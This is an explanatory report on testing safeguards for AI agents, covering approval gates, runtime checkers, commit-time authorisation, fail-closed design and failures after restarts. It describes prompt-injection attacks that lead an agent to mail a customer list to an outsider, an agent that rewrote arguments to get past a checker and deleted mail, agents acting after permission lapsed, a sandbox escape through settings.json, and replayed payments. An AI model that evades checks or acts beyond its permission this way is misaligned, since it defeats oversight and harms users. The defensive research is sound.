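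Limiting each approval to a single use matters even when the approval is bound to one exact action. Reusing it can then only repeat that action, but this could mean losing money on a second payment rather than just the nuisance of a duplicate email. A crash at the wrong moment can also make a system carry out an approved action twice, as a later section explains.

### Effects beyond the approved call

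Sometimes the approved call runs exactly as shown but triggers other actions. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in its title for approvals whose record identifies the command correctly but omits effects of what the command starts. *Approval Laundering* (2026) uses "approval laundering" for mismatches between the approved action and the one that runs. In one case from the Zhang and Xia paper, a coding agent got approval to install a project's software packages. The installation also ran a script and wrote a file, neither of which the record mentioned. Nothing malicious happened, but an attacker who controlled one of the packages could cause harm the same way.

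Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with what then ran, sorting effects into six broad classes, including file changes and network use. Read literally, 40 records omitted at least one class of effect that occurred. The count fell to 17 when they applied general knowledge of what such commands do, and to 13 when they also used the configuration files available before the run.

A better approval rule cannot make up for a record that lacks the necessary information. Suppose two installations produce identical records, but only one should go ahead. A rule that uses only the record gives both the same chance of approval, even if it decides at random, so it can't always approve the right one and refuse the other.

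The researchers propose predicting the effects beforehand and including them in the record. On 17 new workflows, this reduced missed effects from 10 to 3. But the accompanying policy required extra approval in 17 of 18 cases. In nine of the workflows that ran, it required this approval even though the command alone would have shown everything that happened.

Their six classes are too coarse for the office assistant, since a message to a colleague and one to a thief both use the network. For this assistant, the tester should find out what each tool does internally. If `read_file` sends documents to an outside service for conversion, an employee who approves opening the customer list also approves uploading it.

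### How often people stop a bad request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a session. The testers thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study, and the command never ran. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

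In auto mode, a model reviews each action instead of a person. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused six of the 116 commands it allowed, so the other 110 would have got past both.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. The study also gives no figure for harmless commands that auto mode blocked. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites earlier Anthropic figures of 0.4% for false alarms and 17% for missed overeager actions. Auto mode misses far more risky actions when it is unclear what the user has permitted. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% of them in an independent test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

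People did relatively better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The study asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules in advance. Per-action approval blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the excessive actions than the rules did, and automated review blocked 14.5 points more, so people did slightly better than the automated reviewer. They had only 18 prompts to answer, about everyday matters such as spending and deleting, which may explain much of the contrast with Anthropic's study.

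### Testing the software and the person

A scripted approver is a program that answers approval prompts in a fixed way. If it always refuses, the tester learns whether a refusal stops the message. If it always approves, the tester can try the swaps and reuse described above. If it never answers, or answers too late, the tester learns whether the gate fails closed. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they don't show what an employee would have decided.

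That gap can be large. Suppose the assistant attempts the theft in 9 of 20 runs, as before. The attack success rate is zero if the approver always refuses, but about 39% (0.45 × 0.864) if employees approve as often as Anthropic's testers did. Office staff judging an email may do much better than developers judging a command, but the company won't know until it tests them.

1. Take the prompt exactly as the gate displayed it in an exercised run, and connect it to the test mailbox so that approving it does no harm.
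2. Show it to people who use the assistant, during ordinary work and after their usual number of prompts. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when.
3. Mix in similar legitimate requests, and count how many of those people refuse.
4. Show each person the harmful request once, and count people, not prompts. If 20 people all refuse, the earlier formula puts the upper bound on the approval rate at 13.9%.
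5. Ask afterwards what the message would have done. Someone who refused without understanding it may approve the next one.

The harmful request should be rare in the test. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, which probably made the volunteers more suspicious than an employee who sees one bad request a year. The adaptive attacker from the earlier tests should also try to fool the employee, for instance with an address that resembles a real customer's. Jing notes that people can be persuaded but did not test that part of the system.

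### Fewer prompts or more

One reason to show fewer approval prompts is that users refuse less often as a long session goes on. Users of Claude Code also reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they think harder about an occasional question with an obvious meaning, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than trust, and suggests designing prompts to show whether an action can be undone.

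Too many prompts can also lead people to switch the gate off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

An approval gate cannot stop an action that never requires approval. All the attacks that got past Weng's prototype used programs that it allowed to run without approval. Standing permissions create the same gap. Anthropic reports that nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, and that many of those rules are broad enough to permit almost anything.

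Yan's results also suggest that seeing fewer prompts doesn't automatically make people more careful. Standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, yet more excessive actions went through. Of the 148 that did, people approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then said yes when asked.

The safest way to reduce prompts is to narrow the agent's permissions so that fewer are needed. If the office assistant cannot open the customer list, nobody has to judge whether a message contains it. The gate can then ask about every message to a new outside recipient, showing the full address and where the attachment came from. Asking more often is worthwhile when the action cannot be undone and the person has enough information to refuse it. The company should record prompts per employee per day alongside the attack success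 rate, because a change that doubles the prompts may look good in a short retest but weaken the gate within a week.

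## Checking agent actions at run time

A runtime control, unlike an approval gate, can check every action the assistant proposes, including the hundreds a day that nobody would want to approve by hand. Companies build these checks in many ways and often leave parts out, so the tester should start from a complete design.

### A check in eight steps

The following procedure combines features of several published systems.

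1. Intercept the action, whichever route it takes to the mail server, the files or the network.
2. Put the proposed call into a standard form. Expand aliases and mailing lists, resolve file names to actual files, and decode any encoded text.
3. Look up the authority for the action. Only the administrator's rules and approvals recorded by the harness count.
4. Check each argument against its limits, and find out where its value came from.
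5. Compare the call with earlier actions, including those in other sessions that share memory or files.
6. Decide. Refuse if a rule forbids the call or any check fails to finish. Ask a person if approval is the only thing missing. Otherwise allow it.
7. Immediately before execution, confirm that the permission still holds and that the call has not changed.
8. Record the decision and its reasons, and then what happened in the outside system.

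Interception is easy to get wrong because a control can check only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (2026), which measures this coverage, lists 15 routes from a model's decision to its effect and eight common places to put a control. A gateway in front of the harness receives every tool request in full detail. But the harness can bypass the gateway by starting a tool server on its own machine, and code written by the agent can bypass it by opening a network connection directly.

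Suppose that in the newsletter attack, the company lets the assistant open any file the employee may open and, because staff deal with suppliers, write to outside addresses. The call to `read_mail` passes, and the checker records that the newsletter's text came from a stranger. The call to `read_file` also passes, since the employee has access to the customer list. (Rules written for the task, as in Progent, would probably block it, because the employee asked only for a summary.) The checker records that the list must not leave the company.

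The agent is permitted to use `send_mail`, but the checker blocks this call because of its arguments. The recipient's address appears in the newsletter but not in the employee's request or the company's address book, and the body of the message matches the customer list. The checker records both reasons, and the tester then confirms that the outside mailbox is empty.

If the argument check had missed the attack, the comparison with earlier actions might have caught it, because the assistant read a stranger's text, opened a restricted file and then wrote to an outsider. A single refusal doesn't show whether this second defence works, so the tester should switch off the argument check and run the attack again.

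### Why the check sits outside the model and fails closed

A model that has just read the newsletter may already be following its instructions, so asking the same model whether the email is safe lets the attacker influence the answer. The checker also needs a source of evidence that the attacker cannot write to. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which planted text makes a shop's agent bill the price difference on an exchange to an attacker's gift card without asking the customer. Its checker accepts a customer's agreement only from a separate confirmation record, so the planted text cannot supply that agreement.

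A system fails closed if it refuses an action when the check on that action is missing, broken or late. A careless program can get this wrong. For example, if a rule refuses any recipient on a list of blocked addresses and the list fails to load, the program may treat the list as empty and allow every recipient. LEANGUARD therefore distinguishes a condition that is false from one that it could not evaluate, and refuses the call if there is a single evaluation error.

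Failing closed also stops legitimate work whenever the checker breaks. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, keeps a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping motion or calling for help, available under separate rules. Ordinary actions stop if the checker fails, and the paper warns against running the model's raw command because the checker has crashed. The office assistant hardly needs such exceptions, since most emails can wait a few minutes.

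### Rules, judges and monitors of whole sequences

Designers can check an agent's actions with fixed rules, with another language model acting as a judge, or with a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can use rules or a model, and many systems combine all three methods.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A forbidden recipient, an excessive amount, a missing confirmation | Harm that no rule describes, and facts that the checker does not receive | Someone has to write and maintain the rules, and unusual legitimate work may fail |
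| Model judge | A suspicious purpose, or customer details in altered wording | Facts outside the text it reads, and attacks that also fool the judge | At least one model call per check, and answers that can vary |
| Sequence monitor | A restricted file opened and later mailed, or many small transfers | Unrecorded steps, and links that the agent hides by rewriting data | Stored history, and false alarms when staff reuse content legitimately |

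Fixed rules can be short. LEANGUARD's policies for retail, airline and telecom customer service contain 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of code. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small fixed checks on a call's arguments and the current database can also raise the share of tasks completed, because they prevent wrong changes that the agent could not later recover from.

A model judge can handle cases that a rule's author did not anticipate, but it may lack the relevant facts. Sankar and colleagues used a judge to look for policy violations in runs that LEANGUARD had checked, and audited the 88 runs the judge flagged. Some of the flags were mistaken. In 18 cases, the judge flagged switching on a customer's roaming service, although the system's records showed that the line was abroad. Other flags concerned real requirements that were missing from the rules, such as not handing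 customers to a human too early.

The same study compared LEANGUARD with ToolSafe, which uses a model to judge each call. An executed call broke one of LEANGUARD's rules in 2.0% of runs without any check and in 1.6% with ToolSafe, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate with LEANGUARD was necessarily zero, because the comparison counted only violations of the rules LEANGUARD enforces.

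A sensible arrangement is to apply the rules and the sequence monitor first and give the judge only the calls that pass. The judge should be able to refer an allowed call to a person, but never overturn a refusal. An attacker who fools the judge then still can't make a call that the rules forbid.

### How acceptable steps add up to harm

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent following written maintenance instructions to read a "deployment check" value from a file and put it in a domain name record. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's access key, and whoever controls the domain can read the record. Permission to read the file and update the record does not include permission to publish what the file contains.

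Amounts can build up in the same way. If a rule allows any refund below £100, an agent can pay out £900 in ten refunds of £90, so the checker has to keep a running total. AGATE's designers acknowledge that limits on separate permissions do not create an overall limit. An agent with three permissions for £500 each can spend £1,500.

Agents may also be less likely to refuse an attack divided into ordinary-looking steps. In runs without a checker, Zhang and colleagues found that agents carried out 12 of 46 attacks (26%) that presented the attack story openly, but 23 of 52 (44%) that used routine wording and files. The outright refusal rate was 52% for the first group and 17% for the second. The two groups used different tasks and scoring methods, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

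Ideally, a checker would give the same verdict on the same harm however the attacker divides it into steps. Zhang and colleagues call this decomposition invariance and treat it as a goal they have not yet demonstrated. A tester can check for it by trying to send the customer list through the office assistant in one message, in ten parts, in two sessions a day apart, and as a paraphrase. No customer's details should leave the company in any of these tests.

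### AGATE: checking authority and data sources

AGATE runs two main checks on a tool call, both without a language model. The first checks whether anyone authorised the action. An administrator lists the permitted tools, and the harness records a user's approvals. Each approval covers one exact set of arguments and, by default, expires after 30 minutes or three uses. Text in a document or in the agent's memory can never count as approval.

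The second check examines where the data in the call came from. As the agent reads files and web pages, AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character pieces of their text. When a later call would cross a protected boundary, such as the one between the company and the internet, AGATE compares the outgoing data with those fingerprints. It also blocks a few known dangerous command patterns and requests new approval when an action repeats on the same target.

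Zhang and colleagues ran 76 attack scenarios once on each of two harnesses without AGATE, making 152 baseline runs. They then ran a separate set of 63 scenarios twice on each harness with AGATE installed, making 252 monitored runs. Because the scenarios differ and the paper gives no overall attack success rate for either set, readers cannot tell from these runs how much AGATE reduced successful attacks.

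The harnesses also differed. AGATE could block calls on DeepSeek Harness but only record them on OpenCode. Twelve of the 63 scenarios involved business actions such as refunds and deleting mail. A call to the targeted tool and recipient appeared in all 12 on OpenCode but in only two on DeepSeek Harness. Blocking may not explain the whole difference. The instruction that carried the scenario's content into the agent's context reached only OpenCode, so some attacks on DeepSeek Harness may have failed because the agent never received them properly. Baseline runs of the same scenarios on the same harness would have exposed this problem.

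Of the two calls that went through on DeepSeek Harness, one was a legitimate message to the original recipient. The other got past AGATE. The task was to clean up a mailbox and delete mail permanently only if the user had given standing permission, which a planted memory file falsely claimed. AGATE's data check refused the agent's first attempt. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and the deletion call went through. (The tool was simulated, so no real mail was lost.)

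This parameter-rewriting bypass worked because AGATE's data check compares text, and rewording a call can remove the match without changing what the call does. Zhang and colleagues report this limit and have not fixed it. A company could reduce the risk by requiring a specific approval for every permanent deletion, since rewording a call does not create an approval. In a related scenario with a forged refund permission, AGATE's authority check refused the refund when the administrator had permitted no tools in advance.

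The authority check matters less when the administrator permits many tools outright. In a later round of the 12 business scenarios, it accounted for 5 of AGATE's 28 refusals with 22 tools permitted, and 11 of 19 with none permitted. One attack can produce several refusals, so these counts do not show which setting is safer. The researchers also did not measure how much ordinary work agents could still do with no tools permitted.

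AGATE refused at least one call during six of the 11 ordinary file-processing tasks it was tested on. Of the eight refusals, five blocked legitimate reuse of content, two came from mistaken matches on a file's name, and one applied the data rule correctly. The paper does not report how many of the six tasks failed as a result. An assistant that summarises and forwards documents normally reuses text, so a company should expect to spend time defining which destinations may receive it.

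A tester should pay particular attention to messages with several recipients. When an administrator limits a permission to certain recipients, AGATE accepts the call if at least one recipient it extracts is on the list. A message to a permitted colleague with the attacker copied in might therefore pass the authority check.

AGATE also records its decisions. In the monitored runs, the history rebuilt from stored events matched the live record for all 63 scenarios on both harnesses. The records were therefore consistent, but they could still be incomplete. In an earlier deployment on the personal agent OpenClaw, one effect occurred about 25 seconds after the tool had finished and never reached the log. For the office assistant, someone should compare the checker's log with the mail server's log.

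### LEANGUARD: blocked attacks and blocked work

LEANGUARD's policies are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Its decision rule is:

allow = (at least one permit applies) AND (every requirement holds) AND (no prohibition applies) AND (no evaluation error occurred)

Requirements can refer to earlier events. For example, a requirement can be that the agent has looked up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program applies the written policy correctly. The proof does not show that the policy is right or that every action passes through the checker.

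The tests of LEANGUARD used five Qwen models and two benchmarks. τ²-bench contains 278 customer-service tasks in which the agent must follow a company's policy. DTap includes attacks, placed either in the user's message (direct) or in something else the agent reads (indirect). In the results below, the agent received the reason for each refusal.

| Measure | Without LEANGUARD | With LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|
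| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| DTap telecom only: direct attacks that succeeded | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| DTap telecom only: ordinary tasks completed | 75.1% | 75.3% |

The large drop in completed ordinary tasks on DTap comes mostly from the permissions the researchers chose, which let agents read the customer's records and public data but not change anything. No ordinary task succeeded in travel, finance or legal work, so the lack of successful direct attacks there is little evidence about LEANGUARD. Telecom is more informative because its ordinary tasks rarely needed changes. The medical results are less useful because the checker blocked patient registration, which made most later steps fail. Excluding the medical results,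 the success rate fell from 59.9% to 2.5% for direct attacks and from 60.2% to 24.3% for ordinary tasks.

LEANGUARD allowed no tool call that changed anything in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded on DTap. The harm was in what the agent told the user, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. A checker on tool calls cannot stop this, so the office assistant's summaries need a separate test.

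On τ²-bench, where agents could make changes, LEANGUARD blocked 1,702 calls before they ran. Refusing calls without giving a reason cut the task completion rate to 68.9%. Giving the reason raised it to 70.9%, which is not significantly below the rate without a checker, although the rate for retail tasks was still 7.9 percentage points lower.

Sankar and colleagues also counted refused actions that the agent later completed properly, for instance after getting the customer's confirmation. This happened for 34 of 620 refused actions (5.5%) with plain refusals and 48 of 526 (9.1%) with refusals that gave reasons. These rates are low partly because many refused actions should never have gone ahead. Some were forbidden outright, some had already been done, and many used tools that belonged to the customer. When retesting a checker, a company should therefore sort its refusals by whether the task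 could have been finished properly.

Lean can also search for a corrected call and prove that the policy allows it. The search found an acceptable correction for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong argument, typically in 2 milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections during the tests, so their effect on live work is unknown.

### GuardianAgentBench: mistakes caught by a model judge

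*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests checks that are closer to quality control. Its benchmark has 580 office and customer-service scenarios, about a third of which include a problem such as missing data, an error message or a prompt injection. Before each tool call, three checks look for invalid arguments, skipped steps and unnecessary calls. If a check fails, the agent gets feedback and up to two retries before the system blocks the call and alerts a person. The paper calls the checks rule-based, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes each judgement.

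With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, 151 scenarios failed without the checks, and 30 of those (19.9%) succeeded with them. The checks wrongly blocked two (0.5%) of the 429 scenarios that had succeeded without them. Across six models, the checks raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points and did better than added safety instructions with each one.

The figure for wrongly blocked actions is low, but the same model ran the checks and scored the results. Its scores agreed with human reviewers in 56 of 60 sampled cases, but it might make the same mistakes in both roles. Some of the 30 recoveries may also be luck, because agents can succeed on a second attempt without help. The paper gives no separate result for prompt injection, so its recovery rate doesn't show how many attacks were stopped.

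### When permission lapses before the action

Permission can lapse after the checker allows an email but before the mail server sends it. To close this gap, Santos-Grueiro would check the approval in the same step as the action, as the section on approval gates explained. The full method, commit-time authorization, confirms that:

- the permission is still live;
- the facts it relied on have not changed;
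- any earlier steps it depends on are complete;
- it covers exactly this action;
- the agent may still act by this route.

All five must hold for the same permission. Suppose the employee approves the first draft of a message, then approves a second draft and withdraws that second approval. If a checker tests separately whether there is a live approval and whether this is the latest draft, both tests pass and it sends the second draft, even though the only live approval is for the first.

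Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice such changes by themselves. Five models were given 18 tasks and told to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table shows in how many of 36 runs each model completed the task by making an unauthorised change when the service had no check. Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests.

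| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

A timely notice nearly solved the problem for the three strongest models. A tool for looking up the current status helped much less, except with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other models often didn't use it. With no signal, the agent could have discovered the change in only 14 of the 36 cases, so many of these failures were not the model's fault.

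A model cannot react to a change that happens after its last turn. In tests with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, the software accepted an approval, the owner then made a change, and the software carried out the action without checking again. All 28 such writes went through without authority, while a service with a commit-time check refused all 28 in matching runs.

Checking shortly before the action is not enough. In a set of scripted tests, 12 actions should have failed. A service with no check carried out all 12, and one that rechecked the resource just before acting carried out nine, including all three in which permission lapsed after the recheck. A full check made as part of the write stopped all 12 and still allowed the 12 legitimate actions.

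This is harder when one service holds the approval and another carries out the action, because neither can freeze the other's records. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, in which the approval service issues a short-lived permission for one exact action and the other service uses up that permission as it acts. In tests where the owner withdrew approval after the last ordinary check, the reservation system stopped the action, while all four alternatives let it through every time.

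An issued reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the owner changes their mind. A short expiry time limits this risk but can block legitimate work. On a desktop with 16 workers sharing one client program, almost no action finished within 100 milliseconds. On cloud machines with a separate program for each worker, more than 95% of actions finished within that time when the workers were changing different records.

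Rules that are too broad also cause unnecessary refusals. In the LangChain tests, approval covered a whole support ticket, so a change to a field the agent had not read invalidated the approval. This caused 16 refusals across the five models. For the office assistant, an approval should depend on the recipients and attachments, but a new label on the email thread should not cancel it.

The perfect scores for the protected services need some caution because the service and the program that labelled its results applied the same authorisation rule. The zeros mainly confirm that the check ran where it should, and they cannot reveal a condition that the policy's author forgot. But the experiments do show that task scores can hide unauthorised changes. In three retail tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, the official scorer gave full marks to every change that the agents completed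 after losing permission.

To test this on the office assistant, the tester can pause the system after the first check, withdraw the approval, and then let it continue. The mail server should refuse the message. The same pause is useful for the swapped attachment and the altered mailing list from the approval tests. (The next section covers authorisation records that survive a crash.)

### Testing the checker itself

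A checker that works in every attack replay can still let the attack through if it malfunctions. To test for this, the tester can submit the recorded `send_mail` call, with its invented data and test mailbox, under each of the following faults.

| Fault | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Checker stopped | Ends its process, then submits the call | No message leaves, and the harness reports that the check is unavailable |
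| Checker delayed | Holds back an "allow" until after the time limit | The harness refuses at the limit and ignores the late answer |
| Malformed arguments | Omits the recipient, puts it in the wrong field, or supplies a list where the checker expects one address | The checker refuses and records an error |
| Policy removed | Renames the policy file, then tries an empty one | The checker refuses every call that needs permission and alerts the administrator |
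| Another route | Tries to send the message through a shell command, a second mail tool and a direct connection to the mail server | Each attempt either meets the same check or fails because the route is closed |

The tester should also submit a message that the rules normally allow. It should go through before the fault, fail while the checker is stopped or has no policy, and go through again after the repair. This is often a clearer test than the harmful message, which the mail server might block for some other reason. If the permitted message still goes out while the checker is stopped, the system is failing open.

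Some designs deliberately fail open for lower-risk actions. In *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), the system blocks a high-risk action if its check is late, but a lower-risk action may continue if the system logs it and alerts someone. Repeated delays put the whole system into a restricted mode. The tester of such a design should delay the checker for one high-risk action and one lower-risk action. An attacker might be able to cause the delay by flooding the assistant with mail, so no lower-risk action should be able to send data out.

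The result can also depend on how a company installs the product. One version of AGATE refuses every call if its check fails, another still allows tools that the administrator has explicitly permitted, and the recording-only version allows everything. The test must therefore use the company's own installation. It must also use the real files. When Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent could reach AGATE's stored data, their probe used the default location, but the deployment kept the data elsewhere, so they did not test the real files.

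To test for routes around the checker, the tester can compare the checker's log with the operating system's record of network connections and file changes, much as *guardscope* compares its predictions with events recorded by the kernel. An action that appears only in the operating system's record bypassed the checker. Closing one route can also shift the problem to another. In one OpenClaw deployment, the number of attacks that took effect through file-reading tools rose from three to eight after Zhang and colleagues restricted command execution, although they did not track the same attacks before and after.

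A checker that keeps running but gives wrong answers is harder to spot. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes tests that insert faults between an agent and its tools or checks. In one, the checker lets a forbidden request through and records "pass", so its log looks normal. The researchers keep a separate record of every fault they insert. The tester can insert the same kind of fault in the office assistant by forcing an "allow" for the harmful call, then looking in the outside mailbox. If the customer list arrives, no safeguard after the checker stopped it.

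A monitor can also give wrong answers that no one inserted. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that a monitor for robots missed 38.7% of rule violations in its evaluation while running normally. To find this weakness, the tester has to submit calls known to break the rules while the monitor is working normally, and count how many it allows. Stopping or delaying the monitor would not reveal it.

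## Controls that fail after a restart or recovery

The tests so far keep the assistant running, even when the tester stops its checker. In practice, the assistant also restarts after an update, a crash or a shutdown. A control can pass every replay in one session and fail in the next, because a restart changes the information the harness has and the commands it runs.

| What happens at a restart | How a control on the office assistant can fail |
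|---|---|
| The harness reads its settings again | An administrator turned on the approval gate in the running system but never saved the change, so the gate is now off. |
| Startup commands run | A command that an attacker left in a settings file runs before anyone gives the assistant a task. |
| The assistant reloads its memory | A note that the newsletter planted yesterday, without visible effect, is now in front of the model. |
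| Records held only in working memory vanish | The checker no longer knows that an address came from a stranger's email, or that the assistant has already used an approval. |

### A sandbox that held until the restart

Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox that limits their access to the host, the computer it runs on. MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) is the official record of a flaw in that sandbox, listed as CVE-2026-25725 in the public CVE register of software vulnerabilities. Before version 2.1.2, the sandbox did not protect settings.json if the file was absent when Claude Code started. Malicious code inside the sandbox could create the file and add startup commands to it. When Claude Code restarted, those commands ran outside the sandbox with the host's privileges.

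GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and notes that users with automatic updates received the fix. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on the day the record came out.

A replay within one session would have missed this. The malicious code creates a small file in a folder it is allowed to write to, then tries to reach the host directly. The sandbox blocks the attempt, and the tester records a pass. The file causes harm only at the next start, but by then a careful tester has rebuilt the copy for the next run, which deletes the file. Rebuilding is right between tests, but a restart test has to keep the disk through the restart.

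Even after a restart, the attack would probably have failed on a test copy that already had the settings file, because the flaw appeared only when the file was missing. A tester checking the fix should start without the file, use a harmless marker in place of the attacker's command, and restart before looking for the marker.

Neither advisory mentions removing files that an attacker created before the update. Anyone who ran an affected version should also look for startup commands that nobody remembers adding.

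### One approval, two payments

A crash can cause an approval gate to fail even without an attacker. Suppose the company gives the office assistant a payment tool, and an employee approves one £500 payment to a supplier. An approval service then issues an authorisation token, a code that the bank will accept once.

1. The assistant presents token A. The bank pays £500, and the approval service marks token A as used.
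2. The system crashes before the assistant records the payment.
3. The assistant resumes from its last saved state, which shows an approved payment that nobody has made.
4. It asks for authorisation again. The service sees that token A is used and issues token B for the same approval.
5. The bank accepts token B and pays another £500.

The supplier now has £1,000, although the employee approved £500 and the assistant used each token only once. Xu, Fan and colleagues call this "semantic replay" in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (August 2026). The term refers to repeating an action, not to replaying an attack as a test. Semantic replay can also happen without a crash, when an agent retries after a timeout or hands the task to another agent. Single-use approvals prevent it only if the service counts uses of the employee's decision and keeps that count after a restart.

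Xu and colleagues gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome of each uncertain. In 4,036 of 10,152 runs (39.8%), the agent requested an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost and 46% after a timeout, but 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. A system that tracked only individual tokens issued a new token for every repeated request. These rates don't show how often agents repeat high-risk actions in real use, because every run contained a failure.

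### CapLease and the server ledger

Xu and colleagues' remedy, CapLease, keeps a permanent record of the approval itself, which they define as

α = (σ, e, b)

Here σ is the exact action, including the payee and amount. The employee's act of confirming it is e, and b is the number of times the action may happen. For the supplier's payment, b is 1. The service allows only one record for each combination of action and confirmation, so a request after the crash returns the old record instead of creating a new allowance. If the employee wants to pay another £500, they have to confirm again.

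Each permitted use moves through three states:

- **Issued:** the employee has approved the payment, and the assistant has not yet started it.
- **Prepared:** the service has let the assistant contact the bank and has fixed a reference for this payment.
- **Committed:** the service has a receipt from the bank with the same reference.

The middle state deals with the gap between paying and recording the payment. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, show that changing the order of those two steps does not close the gap. They built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between taking the action and saving its record. Recovery failed in 90 workflows when the action came first, an order that risks doing the action twice. When the record came first, the risk was that the agent would skip an action it had never taken, and recovery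 failed in 93.

With CapLease, an assistant that crashes after preparing a payment finds it still marked "prepared" when it restarts. It then sends the bank the same request with the same reference. If the bank uses the reference to detect duplicates, it returns the first result without paying again.

The protection therefore depends partly on the bank. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted their system in 12,000 test schedules covering twelve points of failure. No action took effect twice when the receiving system ignored duplicates, but duplicates reappeared when it did not. CapLease can limit how often it lets an action start, but a missing reply does not show whether the bank has already paid. Before relying on such a system for email, the company should find out what its mail server does when the same message arrives twice with the same reference.

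Xu and colleagues also built a Server Ledger, which stores the same records and applies the same steps but gives the agent only a pointer to the record. It prevented as many repeats as CapLease. The permanent record matters more than the form of the token, so a company could add such a record to its own payment service without adopting CapLease.

Existing permission systems don't necessarily stop an approval from being reused. Progent allowed every repeated authorisation in a set of 282 workflows. It decides whether a call is permitted and was not built to count the payments made under one approval.

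CapLease has to recognise when two differently written calls are the same action. It missed 0.9% of 324 equivalent pairs with rules written for each tool, and 13.9% without them. It also relies on the tools' descriptions being correct. When the researchers wrongly labelled tools that change things as read-only, 97.1% of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action. Someone should check the payment tool's label before running more complex tests.

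### What a restored checkpoint brings back

After a failure, many agents resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of their state. Users can also restore a checkpoint to undo a mistake. Restoring it resets the agent's state but doesn't reverse payments the agent has made or emails it has sent since the checkpoint was saved.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a receiving system that ignores duplicate requests may still repeat an action if the model writes the reference that identifies each request. In the test, Claude Code, running on the open model Qwen3-32B, made a transfer through a simulated bank and was then restored to a checkpoint from before the transfer. It sent the request again with a new reference, so the bank treated the request as new. This happened in all 10 runs with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 without one.

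Duplication in 10 out of 10 runs puts the one-sided 95% lower bound on the duplication rate at 74%, using the earlier formula in reverse. Ten runs of one model can't support the researchers' claim that restored agents "inevitably" produce different calls. The weakness is easy to avoid, because software can set the reference. CapLease computes it from the stored approval, so the model can't change it.

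Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can also bring back a used approval token. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, lets the agent delete it, and then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent has the token again and no memory of using it, so the employee tells the agent to delete a different customer's data. A service that checked only the token's signature accepted the reused token in both attempts, while one that kept a list of used tokens rejected it. Two attempts are enough here because the signature check is a fixed rule.

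ACRFence, a defence proposed by Zheng and colleagues, would log every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the new call meant the same as a logged one, ACRFence would return the stored result. It would block a call with a different meaning until someone explicitly started a new branch of work, and would warn the agent before it tried to use a credential that had already been used up. They have not built ACRFence, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. The comparing model could also misjudge a call or be manipulated by an attacker. For payments, a fixed comparison of payee and amount seems safer.

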